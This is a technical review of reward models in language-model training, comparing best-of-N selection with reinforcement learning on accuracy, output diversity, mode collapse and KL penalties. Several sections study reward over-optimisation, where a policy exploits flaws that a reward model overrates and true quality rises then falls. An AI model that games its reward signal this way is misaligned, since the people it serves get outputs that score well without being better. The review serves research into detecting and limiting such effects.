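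Suppose a model's one-word replies are Yes and No (40% each) and Certainly and Never (10% each), and it is trained to prefer Yes to No. If training raises the logit of Yes by 1 and lowers that of No by 1, the probabilities of Certainly and Never both fall to about 7%. Their implicit scores fall equally, so the model hasn't learned which of the two is better. An explicit reward model would rank Certainly above Never if the hidden state for Certainly resembled that for Yes. The paper proves that, for one-token answers and fixed hidden states, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen answers stays at 50% throughout training.

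Implicit reward models can do even worse on longer answers. In one experiment, explicit and implicit reward models learned to prefer statements of agreement to statements of disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both types were 100% accurate on those wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100%, but the implicit models fell to about 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong answer.

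The researchers then used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and real preference data. The data came from UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, and RewardMATH, which contains solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Familiar | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
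| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Familiar | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit models did much better when the wording changed. When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, implicit models were nearly 10 points more accurate, which the mechanism doesn't explain. Training on mathematics didn't help either type with chat and code. Best-of-N with a reward model that is 50% accurate is roughly the same as picking at random.

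Earlier results are less favourable to implicit models. Lin and colleagues trained both types on one of three preference datasets and tested them on five others, including chat, summaries and answers to web questions. The two were about equally accurate on familiar data, but the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the unfamiliar comparisons. It also did better when the data changed only from Reddit summaries to news summaries, or from one set of answer-writing models to another. With UltraFeedback as the training data and Gemma 2B as the base, the explicit model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of the benchmark RewardBench, and the implicit model scored 71.7%. The later result for mathematics and code was the reverse, but the base models and test questions were different. Explicit models therefore look safer for changes of wording, but it is not settled which type is better for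 changes of subject.

The choice between an explicit and an implicit reward model affects how well the reward model guides later training. Lin and colleagues repeatedly sampled answers from a Gemma 2B model, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

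An implicit reward model can learn to rank answers through token probabilities without learning to write them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* shows this with Hamiltonian cycles, closed routes through a graph that visit every point once, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit model distinguished correct from incorrect cycles 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit one, but didn't produce a single correct cycle when asked to write them. This is evidence against the idea that implicit models rank badly because they also have to learn to write good answers.

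### Benchmarks and recent training runs

Most developers compare reward models on a benchmark of labelled pairs before using them. The benchmark score should predict the results of best-of-N better than those of RL, because best-of-N uses only the reward model's ranking of candidates. But the benchmark's pairs must still cover similar subjects to the generator's candidates and differ in quality by similar amounts. An experimenter could test how well a benchmark predicts best-of-N results by running best-of-N with a dozen reward models on one generator and checking whether the results rank the reward models in the same order as the benchmark. Repeating the test on unfamiliar inputs would show whether the benchmark is still useful there.

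In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that RewardBench was useful for RL mainly for rejecting bad reward models. Reward models with low scores usually led to poorly aligned models, but the one with the highest score didn't always lead to the best. They trained reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 92.0% to 95.2%. The larger models were also less easily swayed by style and more reliable on unfamiliar outputs, which is easy to overlook when scores differ by about 3 points.

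The same work reports that RL often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unfamiliar to the reward model, because the scores were inaccurate or misleading. The team therefore drew the RL prompts from the reward model's own training data and left out mathematics and competitive programming. In an early run that included mathematics prompts, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell by 2%.

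Even with familiar prompts, this RL stage made an 8-billion-parameter model worse at following exact instructions, such as word limits. Its instruction-following score fell from 66.3 to 45.5, while its score on a benchmark of difficult chat requests rose from 71.7 to 89.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the reward model, which gave higher scores to answers that people like, even when those answers broke the constraints.

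*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, September 2026) describes a similar problem. The team trained a 106-billion-parameter open model with RL against an 8-billion-parameter open reward model, and tried prompts from three public preference datasets. The reward model separated preferred from rejected answers most widely on HelpSteer3, which has varied and complex instructions, with average scores of 9.6 and 3.0. This made HelpSteer3 look like the best choice, but during RL on its prompts the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score their model's answers to these prompts. Harder prompts could also have slowed the rise, but the case shows why a wide separation on a dataset's own answers is weak evidence that a reward model can score new answers reliably.

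They also excluded prompts about instruction-following and tool use, because the reward model couldn't judge whether an answer met complex constraints. They used 75,815 simpler prompts from HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, after removing examples with empty or broken answers. With these prompts, the model's win rate on difficult chat requests rose from 83.1% to 89.1%, and its scores on the other benchmarks they monitored changed by at most 1.3 points.

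Both teams ran RL, so their results don't show how best-of-N would have done on the same prompts. The harm would probably have been more limited, because a misleading score in best-of-N affects only the answer to the current prompt and can't make a bad answer more than N times as likely. In RL, a misleading score changes the weights and can damage unrelated abilities, as seems to have happened with scientific reasoning. Running best-of-N with the same reward model on the rejected prompts would test, with little compute, whether the scores themselves were wrong.

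### What selection cannot reach

Even a perfect reward model can't select an output that the generator never samples. If the generator gives a good answer with probability p, at least one of N samples is good with probability 1 − (1−p)ᴺ. For N = 16, this is 81% when p is 0.1, 15% when p is 0.01 and under 2% when p is 0.001. An unfamiliar input can lower p sharply without affecting the reward model.

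Selection could beat RL on single-step requests but lose to it on requests with several steps. Suppose an SFT model completes any one step 30% of the time, and RL raises this to 80%. On a single-step request, at least one of 16 SFT samples succeeds 99.7% of the time, so a perfect picker beats one output from the RL-trained model. If a request has three steps and each succeeds independently, a single SFT output completes all of them only 2.7% of the time. At least one of 16 SFT samples then succeeds 35% of the time, compared with 51% for one output from the RL-trained model. RL does better here because it can improve each step separately, while selection needs one sample with all three steps right.

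This may be why Kirk and colleagues' RL-trained model held up best on Sequential Instructions. It can't be the whole explanation, because that model also beat best-of-16 on familiar instructions. Running a perfect picker on the multi-step requests would show whether best-of-16 did worse there because of the SFT model's samples or the reward model's choices.

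## Measuring what the reward model does to diversity

Selection can make answers more or less varied. Measures of variety sometimes give conflicting results about which has happened, because some respond to wording and others to meaning or errors.

### What the measures count

Kirk and colleagues used three measures. The simplest counts distinct n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, for n from 1 to 5. Dividing the count by the length of the text penalises long outputs. Suppose a source draws words at random from a vocabulary of 1,000. A sample of 100 words contains about 95 different ones, and a sample of 1,000 words contains about 632, so the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.63 although the source hasn't changed. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing by the number that random drawing would produce at the same length:

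EAD = D / (V·[1 − (1 − 1/V)ᶜ])

Here D is the number of distinct n-grams, c is the total number and V is the size of the vocabulary. EAD is about 1 for both samples. The correction is only partial for real text, because such text uses a few words very often and most words rarely.

The second measure is embedding distance. A separate network turns each output into a vector, and the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between vectors. It is meant to capture differences in meaning, and it can move in the opposite direction to EAD. When Karouzos and colleagues had Olmo 3 write stories, the finished reasoning version used more varied language than the base model (EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80) but wrote more similar stories (embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20).

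Embedding distances have to be compared with a reference point. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8, while answers paired at random across requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They compared answers that expressed different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief", and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas.

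With that embedding model, a distance of 0.3 can mean that two answers share only the request. This doesn't explain the whole effect, since the original same-request pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. Jiang and colleagues also describe their random pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline. Neither study includes human answers to the same requests, so neither can show that models vary less than people do.

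The third measure uses natural language inference (NLI). A classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and a set of outputs scores higher if it contains more contradictions. NLI diversity can mislead because mistakes also contradict one another. When Karouzos and colleagues stopped the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from reasoning before it answered school mathematics problems, its accuracy dropped and its NLI diversity rose from 0.70 to 0.87, while embedding distance stayed the same. They attribute the rise to a wider variety of wrong answers.

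Entropy can be computed without a second network, but it counts two paraphrases as different outputs and does not measure quality. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) use entropy to measure diversity in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*. They illustrate the problem with quality using two models that have equal entropy, even though one spreads its probability over only good answers and the other gives some of it to bad ones.

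The most direct way to measure diversity is to count distinct answers, which works well for names or numbers. For longer texts, this requires deciding which outputs express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 750 metaphors about time by what each compared time to. They summarised the labels as an effective number, the exponential of the entropy, which equals 3 if three ideas are equally common. The effective number was 6.23, although 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. Much of the variety came from 132 answers that listed several metaphors. Among the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86.

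The same study shows that an intervention can raise one measure of diversity without clearly raising another. Asking each model to write as a poet who avoids clichés led to a 66% increase in the number of directions in which its answers' embeddings varied. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance.

### How length and temperature distort them

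Longer outputs can have more similar embeddings even if their individual sentences vary just as much. Suppose, as a simplification, that a text's embedding is the average of its sentence embeddings, each the sum of a shared topic vector and an independent random vector of equal magnitude. The cosine similarity between two texts of L sentences is then about L/(L + 1). This is 0.5 for single sentences, 0.8 for four sentences and 0.9 for nine, so embedding distance falls from 0.5 to 0.1 purely because of length.

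This matters for best-of-N because many reward models favour long answers. If the selected answers have lower embedding distance than the generator's, the experimenter should check whether the difference remains after cutting all outputs to the same length or comparing only outputs of similar length. Schaeffer and colleagues could rule out length as the explanation in their test of reworded prompts, because the wording that raised diversity most also produced the shortest answers. Kirk and colleagues could not rule it out for instruction-following, where their RL-trained models wrote longer answers than the others. They saw no meaningful differences in diversity between the models on that task, and suspected that the measures suit outputs of about a sentence.

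Entropy, by contrast, increases with answer length because it adds up over tokens. A 200-token answer at 0.5 nats per token has 100 nats of entropy, twice as much as a 100-token answer at the same rate. Dividing by length corrects for this but hides how many different answers the model can give.

Temperature affects every measure, as the cat-naming example showed. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity at temperature 1 and Karouzos and colleagues at 0.6, so comparing their scores reveals little about their models. A higher temperature can't restore variety that training has almost completely removed. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls when every option should have been equally likely. On some prompts, the gap between the logits of two options was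 above 14. A gap of 14 makes one option about 1.2 million times less likely than the other at temperature 1, and still about 1,100 times less likely at temperature 2.

### Variety within one input and across many

Per-input and across-input diversity are linked by an identity from information theory. Let X be an input drawn at random and Y the model's output for it. Then

H(Y) = H(Y|X) + I(X;Y)

H(Y), the entropy of all outputs pooled together, corresponds to across-input diversity. H(Y|X), the average entropy of the outputs for a single input, corresponds to per-input diversity. I(X;Y), the mutual information, measures how much knowing an output reduces uncertainty about which input produced it.

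Suppose a generator writes slogans for four products. It knows only four slogans and gives each a 25% chance whatever the product. One reward model prefers a different slogan for each product, the one that suits it best, and is indifferent among the other three. Another prefers the same slogan for every product. In nats, rounded:

| System | Per input, H(Y\|X) | Link to the input, I(X;Y) | Pooled, H(Y) |
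|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-4, a suitable slogan for each product | 0.97 | 0.41 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-16, a suitable slogan for each product | 0.07 | 1.32 | 1.39 |
| Best-of-16, one favourite for all products | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |

With the first reward model, best-of-16 gives nearly the same slogan every time for a given product, but the slogans pooled across products are as varied as before. The outputs have become more specific to their inputs by exactly as much as they have become less varied for each input. With the second reward model, per-input entropy falls just as far, but the outputs become no more specific to their inputs, so the pooled slogans are less varied. Measuring across-input diversity could distinguish the two reward models, but it would show no difference between the first one and no selection.

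Pooled entropy is almost impossible to estimate for real texts, because hardly any output occurs twice. Embedding distance has a similar identity that an experimenter can use. If all embeddings have length 1 and c(x) is the average embedding of the outputs for input x, then

across-input distance = per-input distance + variance of c(x)

The variance of c(x) measures how far the typical answer moves from one input to another, so it plays the role of mutual information.

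### What Kirk and colleagues found

On summaries from LLaMA 7B, the RL-trained model had much lower per-input diversity than the SFT model, as measured by EAD and embedding distance, but the two did not differ meaningfully in NLI diversity. With OPT at 6.7 billion parameters, averaged over the three ways of splitting the Reddit data, per-input EAD was 0.79 for the SFT model and 0.07 for the RL-trained one. NLI diversity was also lower after RL, falling from 0.06 to −1.54.

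The methods differed much less in across-input diversity. On both EAD and embedding distance, the LLaMA 7B SFT model was slightly more diverse than the RL-trained model, and best-of-16 was at least as diverse as the SFT model. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model by itself can't explain the across-input loss under RL, because best-of-16 used the same reward model without reducing across-input diversity.

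That is a reasonable inference about best-of-16, but a larger N, closer to RL in strength, might have reduced across-input diversity too. The OPT results also fit this inference less well than the paper suggests. Best-of-64 was slightly less diverse across inputs than the SFT model at all five sizes, by 0.01 on EAD and 0.01 to 0.03 on embedding distance. At the largest size, the RL-trained model had lost no across-input diversity on either measure.

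The embedding distances for OPT at 6.7 billion parameters show the identity at work:

| System | Per-input | Across-input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| RL-trained | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Best-of-64 | Not reported | 0.71 | Unknown |

The RL-trained model wrote almost the same summary each time it saw the same post, but its summaries of different posts varied as much as the SFT model's. Best-of-64 had an across-input diversity of 0.71, but its per-input diversity could still be close to the SFT model's 0.45 or close to zero.

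The main gap in the evidence is that the paper gives no per-input diversity score for best-of-N, with either LLaMA or OPT, so it can't show whether the reward model contributed to the largest loss of diversity it found. This score takes more sampling than the others. Across-input diversity needs only one selected summary per post, which best-of-16 picks from 16 candidates. Comparing 16 selected summaries of the same post takes 256 candidates, or 128,000 for 500 posts, if each selection uses new candidates. Reusing candidates can reduce this.

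### Attributing the loss to a stage

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured a series of models after each fine-tuning step, looking separately at the diversity of next-token predictions and of whole outputs. They found that SFT and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study traced the collapse in diversity on creative tasks to the reward-based step.

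The distinction matters because small changes in token predictions compound. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at each of 50 positions, the model writes the single most likely text about 0.5% of the time. If the probability is 0.99, it does so about 61% of the time. Best-of-N leaves the model's next-token predictions unchanged, so it can change only the diversity of whole outputs. If token-level diversity falls after reward-based fine-tuning, the loss must therefore come from the change in weights, though the reward model may still have determined the direction of that change.

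Removing a generator's wrong answers also lowers diversity if they were wrong in different ways, but it improves the system. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured embedding distance on all outputs and on correct ones only. On a test of following explicit instructions, 83% of the fall in diversity remained among the correct outputs. On short programming problems, only 38% remained, so most of the apparent loss came from eliminating errors.

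The same idea can be applied to best-of-N. An independent judge marks which of the generator's candidates are acceptable, and the experimenter compares the diversity of the selected answers with that of acceptable candidates picked at random. If the two sets are equally diverse, the reward model has only removed bad answers. If the selected answers are less diverse, it has also reduced the diversity of the good ones.

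### Does selection narrow answers by definition?

Best-of-N sampling can increase per-input diversity, even though it keeps one output and discards the rest. Per-input diversity compares several final answers to the same input, each the highest-scoring of its own N candidates, and these can differ more than single draws do. In the earlier four-slogan example, best-of-2 raised entropy when the reward model favoured rarer slogans.

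A short calculation shows what decides the direction. Let the surprisal of an output be −log π₀(y|x), which is high for outputs that the generator rarely writes. Then

change in entropy = change in average surprisal − KL

where both changes run from the generator to best-of-N. For best-of-16 on long texts, the KL term is about 1.84 nats. Diversity increases only if the selected outputs are more surprising than random ones by more than that.

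Suppose the log-probabilities of the candidate summaries are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 nats, and the reward model's scores are also normally distributed, on their own scale. If scores and log-probabilities are unrelated, best-of-16 lowers entropy by 1.8 nats, a small part of the perhaps 60 nats of entropy in a summary. If their correlation is 0.3, typical summaries tend to score higher and entropy falls by 7.1 nats, whereas a correlation of −0.3 raises it by 3.5 nats. For long outputs, then, selection itself reduces diversity only slightly, and the effect depends mostly on whether the reward model gives typical text higher scores.

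Best-of-N selection also needs a model's answers to vary. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* describes a scheme for marking machine-written text that makes a model give the same answer whenever the prompt and the random seed are the same. The researchers had to add randomness to the scheme so that best-of-N had different answers to choose from.

### Do reward models prefer typical text?

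The best evidence of such a preference concerns annotators. Zhang, Yu and colleagues compared helpfulness ratings with base models' probabilities and found a typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that this bias persists as the preference data grows.

Even a slight bias of this kind can have a large effect on best-of-N, because selection uses only the order of the scores. Suppose again that the four slogans have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and that they are equally good. If the reward model adds any positive multiple of log-probability to the quality score, however small, the most common slogan always ranks first and best-of-4 returns it 87% of the time. The effect on the tilted distribution depends on the size of the bias. With a weight of 0.57 on log-probability, one of the two values that Zhang and colleagues estimated, the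 most common slogan's share is 48% at β = 1 and 87% at β = 0.1. When answers differ in quality, a small bias matters less, because it only decides close cases.

Jiang and colleagues collected data that bear on the separate question of whether trained reward models share the annotators' bias. For each of 50 open-ended requests, they had 25 people rate each of 15 answers (18,750 ratings in total). They also had 25 people choose the answer they preferred in each of another 10 pairs per request (12,500 judgements). They then compared the average human judgement with the scores of six reward models that ranked highly on RewardBench.

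The table gives the correlation between human preferences and the difference in reward, for all 500 pairs and for the 300 pairs that most annotators considered similar in quality. The paper calls these Spearman correlations in its tables and Pearson correlations in its main text.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs of similar quality |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.404 | 0.205 |
| INF-ORM 70B | 0.246 | 0.154 |
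| Skywork 27B | 0.172 | 0.032 |
| Nemotron 70B | 0.164 | 0.123 |
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 0.158 | 0.027 |
| QRM 27B | 0.054 | −0.003 |

All six agreed less with people when the two answers were about equally good or when annotators disagreed about the pair. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to answers that people value equally, and that this leads later training to favour one of them too much.

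Part of the fall would occur with any imperfect scorer, because the correlation drops when human preferences vary less within a subset and the scorer's errors stay the same size. Halving the spread of preferences would by itself lower the correlation from 0.404 to about 0.216, close to the Tülu reward model's result. So the comparison doesn't show that reward models are especially bad at judging varied good answers. The low absolute correlations are more worrying for selection, because the reward model's ranking of good answers contains little information about what people prefer.

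Best-of-N acts on that ranking anyway. Suppose a generator gives four equally good answers with a probability of 25% each, and the reward model ranks them in an arbitrary but fixed order. Best-of-16 then returns the top-ranked answer 99% of the time. Variety nearly disappears even though the reward model doesn't favour typical text, and people like the answers no better than before. If the reward model ranked the answers randomly each time, all the variety would remain.

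Another result in the study fits typicality bias. The researchers scored the same pairs with 56 language models, using only how predictable the answers were under each model. These scores correlated with human preferences at between 0.31 and 0.46, higher than the correlations for five of the six reward models. If higher scores mean more predictable answers, as seems likely, people tended to prefer the more predictable answers. However, most of these language models were instruction-tuned, so the result doesn't directly replicate the finding about base models. Differences in length or fluency could also explain some of the correlation.

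None of these correlations shows whether the reward models themselves prefer predictable text. If people's preferences correlate at 0.42 with predictability and at 0.17 with a reward model's scores, the correlation between predictability and reward could be anywhere from −0.82 to 0.97. The experimenter has to measure it directly by comparing reward with the generator's log-probability, as before, but on answers of similar length that people rated as equally good. Repeating this with reward models trained on shuffled labels would show how much of any preference for typical text came from the annotators.

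## Why reinforcement learning departs from selection with the same reward model

Best-of-N and RL can produce different text even with the same reward model. The second term of the decomposition, RL − selection, measures this difference. RL stores preferences in the weights, so it also affects inputs that the reward model never scores. It trains the language model on its own outputs, which change during training and may stop resembling the reward model's training data. A training run can also end well before reaching the tilted distribution.

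### Effects on inputs that the reward model never scored

In Bhatnagar's image study, RL improved images for prompts that its reward could not have scored. The reward came from an object detector that recognises a fixed list of objects, and 140 of the test prompts asked for everyday objects outside that list. With one image per prompt, the original generator was correct on 67.1% of these prompts and the RL version on 92.8%. Best-of-N with the same reward couldn't have produced this gain, because it selects images by their reward scores. The generator had apparently learned something more general than how to draw the listed objects, such as how to count or arrange things. However, the test prompts used the same templates as the training prompts, so only the objects were unfamiliar.

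The same study allows a rough check on whether RL reached the tilted distribution. If the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct image by e^(1/β), the same factor for every prompt. In Bhatnagar's results, the odds rose about sixfold on average, but sampling noise could not explain 69% of the variation between prompts. A constant factor would have given the RL version an accuracy of 61.5%, but its actual accuracy was 68.0%. The gains were larger on prompts where the original generator was weaker. Training on many prompts can have this effect if they share a skill that the generator lacked, whereas reweighting each prompt's images at one fixed strength can't. Some of the variation may also arise because the judges in this test did not apply exactly the same reward as the training.

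### Over-optimisation

Every candidate in best-of-N comes from the same fixed generator. In RL, each update changes the generator, and the reward model then scores the new outputs. If the reward model overrates some kind of output, that kind appears more often in the next batch and pushes the generator further in the same direction.

The PPO runs of Kirk and colleagues drew 256 outputs per step. Suppose one summary in 10,000 has a flaw that the reward model greatly overrates. At first, the flaw will appear about once every 39 steps. If each later step multiplies the odds of a flawed summary by 1.5 (an invented figure), about half of all summaries will be flawed after another 23 steps. Best-of-16 could raise their frequency to at most 16 in 10,000.

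Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the consequences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones, by best-of-N and by RL. With d = √KL, the large model's score, measured from the starting model's, followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)

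RL: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. The constant α reflects the initial gain, and β reflects the damage from over-optimisation, not the strength of the KL penalty. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for RL.

An example with invented constants shows why this matters when comparing best-of-N and RL at equal KL. Suppose α is 1 for best-of-N and 0.55 for RL, and β is 0.2 for both.

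| KL (nats) | N needed | Quality, best-of-N | Quality, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.84 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.66 |
| 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) | 0.92 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 | 1.09 |
| 33 | about 580 trillion | −0.86 | 1.15 (peak) |

In this example, selection does better than RL at a KL of 1.84 and 6.25 nats, but RL does better at 16 nats, so the sign of the second term can depend on the KL at which the experimenter compares them. RL also needs about five times as much KL as selection to reach its peak. An experiment with only best-of-16 would not show selection over-optimising.

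Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more strongly than these exact formulas. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models to write stories using online DPO. The model writes two stories for a prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair before writing more. Like PPO, online DPO trains the model on its own changing outputs. A separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on Reddit votes about stories, served as the reference for quality.

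Quality is measured as an Elo rating, which summarises wins and losses in paired comparisons. The rating of one writer, trained with a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before its verdict, rose to 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. Across eight set-ups, writers lost an average of 130 points between their peak and the end of training with reasoning judges, and 60 points with judges that gave a verdict directly.

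A weaker penalty did no visible harm over the range tested. Among the snapshots with a recorded KL value, the best rating was 357 with the strongest penalty and 1,122 with the weakest, so these runs may not have gone far enough for over-optimisation to outweigh the gains. Only smoothed KL values remain for the runs, so they can't be used to test the 2022 formulas.

### Accurate reward models that train worse models

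An accurate reward model can still be a poor target for RL if its scores vary too little. Consider a model with one adjustable logit for each possible output. The gradient of the average reward with respect to the logit of output y is

π(y|x)·(r(x,y) − r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward of the model's outputs. If the reward model gives almost the same score to everything the model currently writes, all these gradients are close to zero and training hardly moves. This is why *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* considers the variance of the reward as well as its accuracy.

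Suppose a model writes poor, fair and good answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and their true quality is 0, 1 and 2. One reward model ranks them correctly, with scores of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. Another scores them 0, 2 and 1.8, wrongly ranking fair answers above good ones. The first is better for best-of-N, but a small gradient step with the second raises true quality about 120 times as much, because it separates poor answers clearly from the rest. This advantage is temporary, since long training with the second would lead to fair answers instead of good ones.

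Multiplying the first reward model's scores by 100 would remove most of its disadvantage here. Many RL implementations, including that of Kirk and colleagues, achieve a similar effect by rescaling the advantages (how far each reward is above or below the algorithm's estimate) to a standard spread. But rescaling a whole batch doesn't help if the scores vary widely for some inputs and hardly at all for others.

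Raychev and colleagues found that more accurate judges did not reliably train better writers. Reward variance doesn't directly explain this, since their judges gave only a verdict, not a score. Reasoning judges agreed with the reference model more often than direct judges at every size, but the direct judges trained the writer with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate experiment with one reasoning judge, a checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%.

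One possible reason is that the accuracy test used stories by people, while the judges compared stories by a model that was changing. The preference for direct judges could also come from the reference, which is itself a direct judge from the same model family. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories, it chose the one by the writer trained with the direct judge 42 times, too close to half to confirm the advantage. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one with supervised learning and the other with RL, so the comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training.

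### Does the objective or the optimiser remove variety?

The tilted distribution is the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, so any loss of variety in it comes from the objective. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* showed that this loss can be extreme when the penalty is weak. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes collapse to the objective, arguing that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, which gives rare outcomes more weight. Probabilities then tend to become proportional to rewards, so two outcomes with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 end up almost equally likely.

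*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse only in the sense that every output with a probability above zero in the starting model keeps one. The proof uses the same tilted distribution. The remaining probability can be so small that a user sees almost no variety. In the earlier example, with rewards of 1.00 and 0.99 and a β of 0.001, the worse output keeps a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so it would appear in fewer than 0.1% of sets of 16 samples.

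The optimiser can also remove variety that the objective would preserve. Suppose a model gives a correct answer A 40% of the time, an equally correct answer B 10% and a wrong answer C 50%, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the tilted distribution, and in best-of-N with random tie-breaking, A stays four times as likely as B. But the gradient in the previous section is proportional to an answer's current probability, so the logit of A rises four times as fast as that of B. After five gradient steps of size 1 without a KL penalty, the probabilities are about 76%, 10% and 14%, and A is about eight times as likely as B. A tilted distribution with the same share of wrong answers would give A about 68% and B 17%. With a KL penalty, exact gradients would eventually restore the original ratio, but training may stop long before that.

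In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that ordinary PPO removes more variety than the reward requires. They added a bonus for text that a small auxiliary network predicts poorly, and withheld it whenever the model chose its most likely token. The table shows their results for Gemma 2B's summaries of Reddit posts. It gives distinct n-grams as a share of all n-grams, and the reward score comes from the reward model used in training.

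| Training | Distinct n-grams | Average embedding similarity | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.40 | 0.54 | −0.52 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| RLHF with the bonus | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

The bonus recovered part of the lost variety without lowering the reward, so some of the loss under ordinary RLHF was avoidable. With Gemma 7B, the reward score was 2.02 both with and without the bonus, but the share of distinct n-grams rose only from 0.12 to 0.14. Neither model came close to its SFT version. The study has no best-of-N or tilted-distribution results for comparison, so the remaining loss could come from the reward model, the objective or the optimiser.

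Quality ratings can also stay high when a model's stories lose variety. In one of Raychev and colleagues' set-ups with a direct judge, 94% of the writer's stories began with the same line when its rating peaked, but the reference model still rated these stories highly.

### Conflicting results on the KL penalty

If the KL penalty works as intended, strengthening it should keep the model closer to its starting point and preserve more variety. When Sun and colleagues raised the penalty coefficient from 0.05 to 0.075 with Gemma 2B, diversity rose and the reward score fell, both in ordinary RLHF and with their bonus.

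Kirk and colleagues had found the reverse with LLaMA 7B. They tried penalty coefficients of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 on summarisation, and higher values reduced diversity and generally lowered quality.

Both studies could be right about their own settings. They used different models, reward models and implementations, and a coefficient can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the rewards. Kirk and colleagues also covered a hundredfold range of coefficients, while Sun and colleagues tested two nearby values. Still, the result at high coefficients is hard to explain from the objective. As the penalty becomes very strong, the tilted distribution approaches the SFT model, so its diversity should approach the SFT model's. If diversity falls instead, training has probably not reached the optimum.

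Rescaling advantages might be responsible. Near the optimum, differences in advantage are mostly noise, and rescaling enlarges them until they produce a full-sized update. Outputs that lose probability by chance then appear less often in later batches, so they have fewer opportunities to regain it. Neither paper tests this explanation, but running the same sweep with and without rescaling could.

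### How many samples match one from an RL-trained model?

Two comparisons from 2026 measure the difference between RL and repeated sampling in more detail. Both used rewards that could be checked automatically instead of rewards based on human preferences. One used an object detector and the other used known answers to mathematics problems. Their results may not carry over to RLHF, where the reward model can be wrong in more ways.

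Bhatnagar defines an exchange rate as the smallest N at which best-of-N from the original generator is as accurate as one image from the RL version. With a perfect picker, the overall rate was about 8 (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). For prompts that don't specify a position, the rate was about 4 according to the automatic judges and about 3 when a person looked through the images.

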